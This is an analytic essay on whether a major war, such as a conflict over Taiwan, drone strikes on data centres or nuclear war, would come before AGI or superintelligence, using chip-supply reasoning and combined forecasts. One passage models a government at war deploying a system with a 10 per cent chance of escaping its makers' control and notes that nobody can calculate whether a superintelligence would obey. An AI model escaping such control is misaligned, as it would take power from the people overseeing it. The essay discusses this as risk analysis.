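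Missiles would do more lasting damage. Tom's Hardware reports that a researcher at Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has six major factories, suggested a single Chinese missile hitting the park could cut world GDP by 6 to 10 per cent. That is probably too high for one missile, since an estimate published by Insurance Journal (2026) puts the first-year loss from an entire war over Taiwan at 6.6 per cent of American GDP and 11 per cent of Chinese GDP. A loss on either scale would also leave investors with much less money for AI.

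Sanctions could stop production even if the factories survived. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, expect sanctions after an invasion to shut down most of the world's AI chip production, whether or not it led to a wider war.

Existing chips would keep working. Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips had doubled every year, that each chip lasted exactly five years, and that deliveries suddenly stopped. Most of the chips would be new, so the stock would shrink slowly at first. About 90 per cent would be left after two years and 52 per cent after four, but none after five. Owners would try to make their chips last longer, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, puts the usual life of an AI chip at only a few years.

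Better software could partly make up for the missing chips. Suppose it also doubles what each chip can do every year, and that superintelligence needs five times the effective computing power available when the war begins. Without a war, developers would reach that level in about fourteen months. With no new chips, they would need about two years and seven months. If superintelligence needed ten times as much, peacetime developers would get there in twenty months, but wartime developers would never get there with the old chips, because effective computing power would peak at about eight times its starting level. These figures somewhat overstate wartime progress, since software experiments would need chips too. The same war could therefore delay a singularity by a year or two if it was already close, or by as long as it took to replace the factories if it was more distant.

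Estimates of the time needed to rebuild vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report estimating that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion predicting that microprocessor output would stay at the level of the early 2000s for about 15 years. The short estimate assumes that rivals such as Samsung and Intel can still get the supplies they need. The long one is more plausible if the war also destroys the many smaller Taiwanese suppliers that those rivals depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations says only that replacing Taiwan's capacity would take years. TSMC took about four and a half years to bring its first Arizona factory from announcement in May 2020 to high-volume production, in peacetime and with experienced engineers from Taiwan.

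Losing TSMC's engineers might matter more than losing its buildings. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compared German and Austrian university departments from which the Nazis had removed Jewish and other scientists with departments that Allied bombers had damaged. Bombing reduced output temporarily, but the departments that lost scientists were still producing less decades later. A university department is much easier to rehouse than a chip factory, but TSMC also depends on skills its staff have built up over many years.

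Analysts disagree about whether an invasion of Taiwan would harm AI development more in the United States or in China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that it would harm Western AI much more, because China has invested heavily in its own chip industry. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* is less certain, because China also uses chips made in Taiwan, and the United States would have a larger stock of chips, Intel's factories and TSMC's Arizona site. The United States would also almost certainly stop selling chips to China.

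China might capture Taiwan's chip factories intact. The Baker Institute (2024) includes a coercive takeover of TSMC among its scenarios and compares the company to the Škoda Works, the Czechoslovak arms maker that Germany acquired when it occupied the country in 1939. But a chip factory needs foreign parts and willing engineers, and China would have trouble getting either after a war. The United States could also agree to share Taiwan's chips in return for peace, in which case a crisis over Taiwan could speed up Chinese AI.

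### Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates and exploded near a third in Bahrain. Water from the fire-suppression systems added to the damage. The Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

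AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres with their own power and cooling, so that a region can keep running if one zone fails. The first strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Several large banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline.

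AWS's Bahrain region was still offline in mid-September. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that AWS then announced it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. Engineers were still working on the other two Emirati zones. The company promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027 but gave no date for reopening.

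AWS began advising its customers in Bahrain to move to other regions after the March damage, and most did so before the April failure, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Others later restarted elsewhere from backups. The Emirates is now revising its plans for a large AI data centre project and may spread the buildings out, put some underground and make them blast-resistant.

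Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the American military, and AWS declined to comment. There is no sign that Iran wanted to slow AI down. Even so, cheap drones helped to close a cloud region for at least five months. But the strikes had little obvious effect on AI progress elsewhere, because customers could move to undamaged data centres.

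An AI company could easily protect a finished model by copying it to another continent. Continuing to train a larger model would be harder, because the company would need tens of thousands of unused chips in one place. It might not find them if a war between great powers had damaged data centres in America, Europe and Asia at the same time.

### War as a spur to research

The Second World War sped up the development of several technologies. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, after spending about $2 billion and employing some 130,000 people at the project's peak. British scientists brought a powerful new radar transmitter to America in 1940, and the laboratory that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up to develop it grew to nearly 4,000 staff. In computing, British codebreakers were using the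 electronic machine Colossus by early 1944, and the American army paid for another, ENIAC, to calculate the paths of shells.

In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the American agency that ran most of this research, apart from the atomic bomb. They compared places and technologies that received many of its contracts with those that received few. Places with more wartime research became centres of invention in the same fields and had more new technology companies and jobs, and the effect lasted until at least the 1970s. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found a similar benefit from defence research in general. When defence spending raised government-funded research in an industry by 10 per cent, private companies in that industry increased their own research by about 5 or 6 per cent.

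The Second World War slowed some technological work. An air raid destroyed Konrad Zuse's pioneering Z3 computer in Berlin, and the German authorities rejected a proposal for an electronic computer. The economic historian Alexander Field argues that mobilisation made even American manufacturing less productive, as factories switched to unfamiliar products and struggled with shortages. In 1942 the German government decided against a full-scale atomic bomb project because it did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. A government at war may likewise neglect superintelligence if it expects the war to end before the technology is ready.

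Present wars have mainly encouraged narrower kinds of AI. Ukraine and Russia both use drones that can follow a target after losing contact with the pilot. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together the four contracts are worth less than 1 per cent of what TSMC plans to invest in Arizona. In 1940 governments could transform radar research because private companies were spending little on it. Companies now spend so much on AI that a wartime government might deter more private investment than it added in public money.

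Governments could, however, help in other ways, such as ordering power companies to connect data centres first, waiving planning rules and forcing rival companies to work together. If three companies each owned a third of a country's AI chips, pooling them would triple the size of the largest possible training run without any new chips.

### Why a government at war might take more risks

A government that is losing a war has more reason to use AI it does not trust. Suppose that peace or victory is worth 100 to a country, defeat is worth 20 and losing control of a superintelligence is worth 0. Engineers offer a system that would guarantee victory but has a 10 per cent chance of escaping their control. In peacetime, using it would reduce the expected value from 100 to 90, so the government would refuse. In a war that the government had a 50 per cent chance of losing, the expected value would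 be 60 without the system (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) and 90 with it, so the government would accept.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that if leaders come to take AGI seriously during a war, there will be secret crash programmes with little room for safety research. The secrecy would make mistakes harder to catch. The paper also predicts assassinations and attacks on chip factories and data centres, which could delay AGI significantly if both sides did enough damage. Whether the war brought superintelligence closer would depend on whether governments added resources faster than their enemies destroyed them.

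Work on superintelligence that began in fear of an enemy could continue after the enemy had dropped out of the race, as work on the atomic bomb did. Many of the bomb project's scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near one, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. The scientists did calculate before testing the bomb that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable calculation for whether a superintelligence would obey its makers.

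### What a nuclear war would have to destroy

A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger, according to a study of how soot would affect harvests that Lili Xia and colleagues published in *Nature Food* in 2022. About three billion would survive, roughly as many as were alive in 1960, when computers already existed. Many would live in the southern hemisphere. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2022) found that Australia and New Zealand were among the most promising islands for producing enough food for their own people after such a war.

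Neither country makes advanced chips, and nearly all the suppliers in Akimitsu's study are in the north. The semiconductor industry took about seventy years to get from the first transistor in 1947 to mass production with EUV machines. Survivors would have books, old chips to take apart and the knowledge that such machines are possible, so they could avoid many dead ends. But they would have fewer specialists, fewer customers and more urgent uses for their labour, so a delay of a century seems plausible.

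People have recovered from severe destruction before. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) found that most bombed Japanese cities, including Hiroshima, regained their former place among the country's cities in about fifteen years or slightly longer. However, those cities had outside help and a working world economy, which would not exist after a war on this scale.

A nuclear war would permanently prevent the singularity only if it killed everyone or left survivors who could never rebuild. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher on global catastrophes, argued in 2020 that even a collapse that killed the great majority of people would be unlikely to lead directly to extinction, because the survivors would be scattered across many places and could live for a while on existing supplies. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks civilisation would probably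 recover, but he worries that people are using up the most easily mined coal, which a second industrial revolution might need.

Whether a major war would delay a singularity or prevent it depends largely on whether recovery becomes harder with time. Suppose that survivors have a 10 per cent chance of rebuilding advanced computing in each century. The chance that they still haven't done so after 5,000 years is only about 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰). But if the chance halves every century, because machines rust and skills disappear, the chance that they never do so is about 81 per cent. These figures are invented and matter less than the direction of the trend. Burned coal can't be replaced, which would make recovery harder, but forests, farmland and populations grow back, and a group that learned to preserve books could start again after many failures.

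### A ban imposed after a war

Survivors with working factories might choose not to use them for advanced AI. That choice would be more likely if they blamed AI for the war, as in de Garis's story, than if they had fought over Taiwan's status. A government that had attacked a rival to get superintelligence first would presumably build it after winning.

Victors have often banned the losers' technologies, but seldom for long. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks, submarines or an air force. Germany trained pilots secretly in the Soviet Union during the 1920s and announced its new air force in 1935. In November 1945 American soldiers wrecked Japan's cyclotrons (machines for nuclear research) and dumped some of them in the sea. Japanese physicists were building new ones within about seven years, with American approval. Iraq's disarmament after 1991 was more effective,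 but it required inspectors, severe sanctions and occasional air strikes against a much weaker country.

A worldwide ban on superintelligence would have to bind the victors as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that inspectors could monitor chip production because so few companies can make AI chips. Monitoring would begin with memory, processor factories and packaging, and with key machines such as ASML's. The paper's greatest concern about chip production is that a country could join the treaty, build up its own industry and then withdraw, since its factories could continue to produce chips for many years.

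A war that destroyed the chip factories would make such a treaty easier to enforce. The remaining chips would wear out within a few years, and inspectors could monitor any new factory from the start. But the war would probably also destroy much of the trust and many of the institutions that a treaty needs. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union, its recent ally, rejected the plan.

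Limits on chips would also become less effective if software improved. If building a superintelligence took 100,000 chips when the treaty began, and better software halved that number every year, about 100 chips would be enough after ten years, few enough to fit in a basement. The treaty would therefore have to restrict research too, and inspectors cannot count ideas as they count chips. The draft is meant to buy time, as the word "premature" in its title suggests. A permanent ban would need an enforcer that remained stronger than anyone who might cheat, and that enforcer would have strong reasons to want superintelligence for itself.

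## Probability estimates of which comes first

Few writers have put a number on the chance that war comes before advanced AI. The most explicit estimate is in a 2023 essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who then directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, then a research engineer at OpenAI. They estimated a 30 per cent chance that war would stop "transformative AGI" from arriving by 2043 if it was otherwise on course. They define this as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. That includes manual work, so it would need cheap and capable robots as well as clever software.

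### How they reached 30 per cent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40 per cent chance of severe war by 2042 and a 75 per cent chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past that year. Multiplying the two gives a 30 per cent chance that war causes such a delay, and so a 70 per cent chance that it does not. They put the chance of delay below 100 per cent because the fighting might stay limited or might begin when the technology was nearly finished.

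The 40 per cent estimate depends mostly on the risk of a conflict over Taiwan. In July 2021, six superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) gave a median 14 per cent chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. If the risk stayed constant, it would be 36 per cent over fifteen years (1 − 0.86³). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also used three yearly polls in which 6, 11 and 7 per cent of international relations experts predicted such a conflict in the next year. They treated those shares as rough probabilities and got 71 per cent over fifteen years. This step is doubtful because an expert who answers "no" could think the chance is 20 per cent or close to zero.

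For a wider war, they found forecasts of 45 per cent for a great-power war by 2043 and 23 per cent for a third world war by 2050. They thought the published figures were probably too high, partly because they had lived through about 35 fairly peaceful years. They leaned towards 30 per cent for a war over Taiwan and 10 per cent for a global war, then settled on 40 per cent for either, because progress towards AGI would give other countries a motive to attack and new weapons.

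They say AI raised their estimate substantially, but it could have added at most ten percentage points, because chances of 30 and 10 per cent already imply a 30 to 40 per cent chance of at least one of the wars, depending on how much they overlap. So even in this estimate, most of the danger comes from an old territorial dispute, not from fear of AI. A Chinese invasion that the United States stayed out of would also count as severe, although it might kill far fewer than ten million people.

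Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also made a rough forecast for 2100, in which the chance that war does not prevent transformative AGI rises from 70 to 90 per cent. They reason that war could easily delay AGI, even by decades, but would seldom stop it from arriving before the end of the century.

### Multiplying ten steps

In their essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list war as one of ten obstacles to transformative AGI by 2043. They multiply the chances of overcoming each obstacle and conclude that transformative AGI by that date is only 0.4 per cent likely. Their estimate would still be below 0.6 per cent if war were impossible.

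In a long critique on the discussion page of the essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a commenter objects that AI does not have to succeed at every step separately. Very efficient software could make up for expensive chips, for example. The commenter compares the essay's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each to be above average. This would give one in 32, when the correct answer is one half.

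Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that each of their probabilities assumes success at the earlier steps, so they have already allowed for connections between the steps. They are aware of the error that comes from ignoring these connections. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as six coin tosses, although a candidate who had survived five stages would have had a better than even chance at the sixth. They also point out that the same ten steps give 41 per cent for 2100, so the method can produce high probabilities.

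Their reply doesn't fully deal with the problem. One step assumes that chip production has expanded massively, in which case Taiwan would probably make a smaller share of the world's chips and a war there would do less damage. The essay also gives no separate probability to events that could put AI back on course. Even a 3 per cent chance that something like a wartime crash programme did so would add about 3 percentage points to the total, more than seven times the original estimate.

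AI progress since 2023 has weakened the estimate further. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that early AI would greatly speed up research, partly because they thought research was limited more by money than by intelligence. By September 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had put the chance of finding suitable algorithms at 60 per cent, of teaching machines quickly enough at 40 per cent and of running them cheaply at 16 per cent. If all three were certain, their estimate of the chance of transformative AGI would rise to about 10 per cent, or about 15 per cent without the risk of war. Robots and chip factories would still be obstacles, but war would then reduce the chance by nearly five percentage points instead of a fraction of one.

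Part of the period these forecasts cover has passed without an invasion of Taiwan or a great-power war. If a 40 per cent risk were spread evenly over twenty years and the first four passed without the event, the risk for the remaining sixteen would be about 34 per cent.

### Current forecasts of war

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has newer forecasts of war. Its forecast for *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* was 22 per cent in September 2026. The part of the rules reproduced in *When will World War Three start?* requires the war to involve countries with a large share of the world's economy or population and to kill at least 10 million people. A country counts as involved if it suffers or directly causes at least 1,000 deaths in the fighting.

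The forecast has hardly moved in four years. It was also 22 per cent in April 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). But it now covers a shorter period, so the same figure implies a slightly higher annual risk, about 1.1 per cent instead of 0.9. Users list the arrival of AGI or superintelligence among the factors that make a world war more likely.

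Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe by 2045, defined as killing at least 10 million people. The median expert gave 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* The table also includes three Metaculus forecasts. The forecast for a war between the United States and Russia comes from Stevens (2021), *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?*, and the one for fighting between the United States and China comes from a list of related questions on Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025).

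| Event | Who made the forecast, and when | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US–China conflict that kills at least 100 people, before 2050 | 87 Metaculus users, October 2025 | 49% |
| World War Three, before 2050 | 3,300 Metaculus users, September 2026 | 22% |
| US–Russia war, before 2050 | 406 Metaculus users, October 2025 | 10% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, by 2045 | 110 experts, 2024 | 5% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, by 2045 | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 1% |

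The gap between 49 and 22 per cent suggests that forecasters expect many clashes between American and Chinese forces to stop well short of a world war. A collision of warships that killed 100 sailors would meet the threshold for the 49 per cent forecast, but it would not be a major war.

Surveys of people who follow world politics are more alarming. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists from November and December 2025. More than 40 per cent expected a world war within ten years, defined as a conflict among great powers on several fronts, with no minimum death toll. Of those, 43 per cent thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. Seventy per cent of all respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50 per cent two years earlier. Twenty-two per cent expected a state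 or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon.

These figures are shares of people, so they can't be read as probabilities. If all 447 respondents thought a world war was 45 per cent likely, none of them would say they expected one, but at 55 per cent all of them would. The sample was also unusual, since about half the respondents were American and roughly three quarters were over fifty.

A United Nations survey of about 1,300 people from government, business and universities has the same limitation. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026), 36 per cent expected a significant share of humanity to feel the effects of a large-scale war within twelve months, and 76 per cent within seven years. The survey ran from 19 February to 24 April 2026, and the bombing of Iran began on 28 February. A war that doubled fuel prices could affect much of humanity without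 killing close to 10 million people. The UN report includes the caveat that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk".

### Dates for AGI

In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. In February it had been April 2033, according to a copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki. The median forecasts behind *AI 2027* were somewhat later than 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also took part in the nuclear study, published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. Its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. Its standard for AGI is high, since the AI must outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80 per cent likely. If half of that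 probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40 per cent.

IFLScience's *450 Experts Predict What The World Will Be Like In 2036* reports that 58 per cent of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected AGI by 2036, and just over 40 per cent expected a world war. The higher figure for AGI doesn't show that respondents think it will probably come first, because the people who expect war may be almost entirely different from those who expect AGI, and those who expect both did not say in which order.

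### A race between two hazards

A simple calculation can combine a forecast of war with a predicted date for AGI to estimate which comes first. Suppose war has a constant annual hazard *w* and AGI a constant annual hazard *s*. In any short period, the chances of the two events are in the ratio *w* to *s*, so the chance that war comes first is *w* ÷ (*w* + *s*).

If the annual hazard of AGI, *s*, is constant, it can be calculated from the median forecast date. The chance that AGI has not yet arrived falls to half by that date, so *s* is about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the number of years until then. The Metaculus median is six years away, which gives 11.6 per cent a year. The institute's median expert date is 24 years away, which gives 2.9 per cent a year.

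At a hazard of 1 per cent a year, roughly what Metaculus users imply, a world war has about an 8 per cent probability of coming before AGI if AGI is six years away (1 ÷ (1 + 11.6)), and about 26 per cent if AGI is 24 years away (1 ÷ (1 + 2.9)). The table gives the same calculation for other wars, with each forecast converted into a constant annual hazard.

| War | Annual hazard | Comes before AGI, if AGI's median is 6 years away | If it is 24 years away |
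|---|---|---|---|
| US–China conflict that kills at least 100 (Metaculus) | 2.8% | 19% | 49% |
| Severe war, including an invasion of Taiwan (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | 2.6% | 18% | 47% |
| World War Three (Metaculus) | 1% | 8% | 26% |
| Nuclear catastrophe (experts) | 0.25% | 2% | 8% |
| Nuclear catastrophe (superforecasters) | 0.05% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Estimates of whether war or AGI will come first depend about as much on what the forecaster counts as a war as on when they expect AGI. Someone who counts a naval clash and expects AGI in 2050 should consider the two almost equally likely to come first. A superforecaster who counts only a nuclear catastrophe and expects AGI in 2032 should be more than 99 per cent sure that AGI will come first.

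Fear of AI could change these results considerably. If it tripled the hazard of a world war to 3 per cent a year, the probability that war would come first would be about 21 per cent for the earlier AGI date and 51 per cent for the later one. Fear of AI would cause two thirds of these wars, so the 21 per cent for the earlier date consists of 14 per cent for a war caused by that fear and 7 per cent for any other world war. The tripling is only an assumption, and the RAND researchers who studied preventive war thought it unlikely.

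The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* comes close to asking which event will happen first. The forecast was 10 per cent in October 2024, with 36 forecasters, and 8 per cent a year later, with 60. The question covers wars before AGI as well as wars in the five years after it, so these forecasters presumably put the chance of a world war coming first below 8 per cent. With a hazard of 1 per cent a year and AGI six years away, the corresponding figure would be about 12 per cent. These forecasters may have expected AGI sooner, or the question may have attracted more optimistic people.

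### Why the hazards are not really constant

The constant hazard for AGI is the least realistic part of the calculation, because it makes AGI as likely in the next year as in any later year. But assuming a fixed arrival date instead changes the results by only a few percentage points. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly six years, a 1 per cent annual hazard of war would give war a 6 per cent chance of coming first, instead of 8 per cent. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly 24 years, the chance would be 21 per cent instead of 26 per cent.

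The hazard of war would probably change too. A preventive attack becomes tempting only when a rival seems close to success, so fear might triple the hazard for just the last two years before AGI. The chance that war comes first would then be about 10 per cent if AGI were exactly six years away and about 25 per cent if it were 24 years away. In both cases, this late increase adds three or four percentage points. Fear that lasted for the whole wait would add far more, especially if the wait were long.

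The singularity might also come later than AGI, which would leave more time for war to come first. If superintelligence took another two years to arrive, the probability that war comes first would rise from 8 per cent to about 10 per cent with a hazard of 1 per cent a year, and from 21 per cent to about 25 per cent with the tripled hazard. The risk might be higher still if one country had AGI during those two years and its rivals didn't.

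Forecast dates for AGI may already allow for war. Metaculus users voted a war between China and Taiwan one of the strongest influences on when AGI will arrive. Traders on a small play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, gave only an 18 per cent chance that such a war would bring AI forward. If forecasters have moved their dates back a little because a war might cause delays, the calculation counts the war twice and slightly overstates the chance that the war comes first.

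AI could also make war easier to start by undermining nuclear deterrence. In October 2025, forecasters answering a Metaculus question by the user will_aldred (2024) gave a 30 per cent chance that deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI. The forecast for a world war by the same point was 8 per cent. Forecasters apparently think deterrence could fail without a world war, since even if every world war came with such a failure, nearly three quarters of the failures would not involve one.

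If AGI never arrives, a world war at any time would come first. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel suggests a 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. In that case, a 1 per cent annual risk of world war gives about a 52 per cent chance of one by 2100. Including this possibility would raise the chance that war comes first from 26 per cent, the figure for the later AGI date, to about 31 per cent.

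### Wars over AI, and wars that kill billions

Forecasts of a war fought specifically over AI are scarce. *AI Warning Signs* was another small play-money market, on whether any country would commit or threaten an act of aggression before 2030 explicitly because of another country's AI advances. It stood at 59 per cent in September 2025. This is weaker support for the theory of preventive war than it sounds, because a public threat would be enough, and governments make many threats that they don't carry out. However, the word "explicitly" could make the figure understate the chance of aggression over AI, since a government that bombed a data centre might give some other reason.

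De Garis's gigadeath war requires far more deaths than any of the wars in the tables. Metaculus' *How much will world population decline after World War 3* (2021) asked about the death toll if such a war happens by 2050. In July 2025, the 26 forecasters gave a median decline of 4.65 per cent, or nearly 400 million people. They gave a 25 per cent chance of a decline below 1.25 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of one above 38.5 per cent. A billion deaths would be about 12 per cent of humanity, so their forecasts imply a 25 to 50 per cent chance that a world war would reach gigadeath. Combined with the 22 per cent chance of a world war, that implies a 5 to 11 per cent chance of a gigadeath war by 2050.

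Other forecasts are much lower. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which about 30 superforecasters and experts on Sanders's team gave a median probability of 2 per cent, or about 0.07 per cent a year, to a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The probability of such a war before AGI would be only about 0.6 per cent if AGI is six years away, or 2.5 per cent if it is 24 years away. A gigadeath war fought over AI would be even less likely, since Russia and the United States could destroy each other for reasons that predate AI.

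De Garis predicted his war for late this century, so forecasts that end in 2050 do not directly contradict him. But he also expected artilects late in the century. If AGI and then superintelligence arrive in the 2030s, his war would have to happen decades earlier than he predicted to come first. Metaculus users do not seem to expect that. Their median forecast for the human population five years after AGI was 8.79 billion, and they gave only a 25% chance that it would be below 8.4 billion, which is slightly more than today's population.

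### How accurate such forecasts have been

Forecasters can sometimes predict a war shortly before it starts. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, international relations experts predicted by three to one in January 2022 that Russia would invade Ukraine, and the invasion began the next month. Forecasts over decades are much harder to test. To test them, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) had to use predictions made in 1988 and 1997.

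Forecasts of rare events are even harder to test. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that the superforecasters are right to put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 1 per cent and that the experts are right to put it at 5 per cent. If no catastrophe happens by then, the chance that the superforecasters were right rises only from 50 to 51 per cent (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95)). A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the experts' estimate.

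In spring 2022, the superforecasting group Samotsvety estimated the near-term risk of nuclear war at 24 micromorts a week, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. J. Peter Scoblic, an expert on nuclear security, estimated 370, about fifteen times as much, as Astral Codex Ten reported. A fifteenfold increase in *w* would raise an 8 per cent chance that war comes first to more than 50 per cent.

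Prediction markets can exaggerate the probability of unlikely events, even when people bet real money. In May 2023, Polymarket put the nuclear risk at 5 per cent for the next 45 days or so, while forecasters on another site, Hypermind, gave 5 per cent for the next six and a half months. Over a full year, those rates would come to about 34 and 9 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain that anyone correcting an exaggerated 5 per cent has to put up $19 for every $1 on the other side. Few people will tie up that much money for a small profit, so exaggerated estimates can persist.

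Forecasters have done badly on AI in at least one large test. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* reports that in a tournament the institute ran, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to AI advances that later happened, while experts on the subject gave 24.6 per cent. These averages leave out advances that didn't happen, so a forecaster who gave every advance a high probability would have scored well. Even so, 9.7 per cent is very low for advances that all happened.

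If forecasters are still underestimating AI, the institute's 2050 date is probably too late, and war has less time to come first than in the right-hand column of the table. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI do not show that their low estimates of nuclear war are wrong too. But they might underestimate how quickly AI could frighten governments, in which case a hazard of war based on the years before AGI would be too low.
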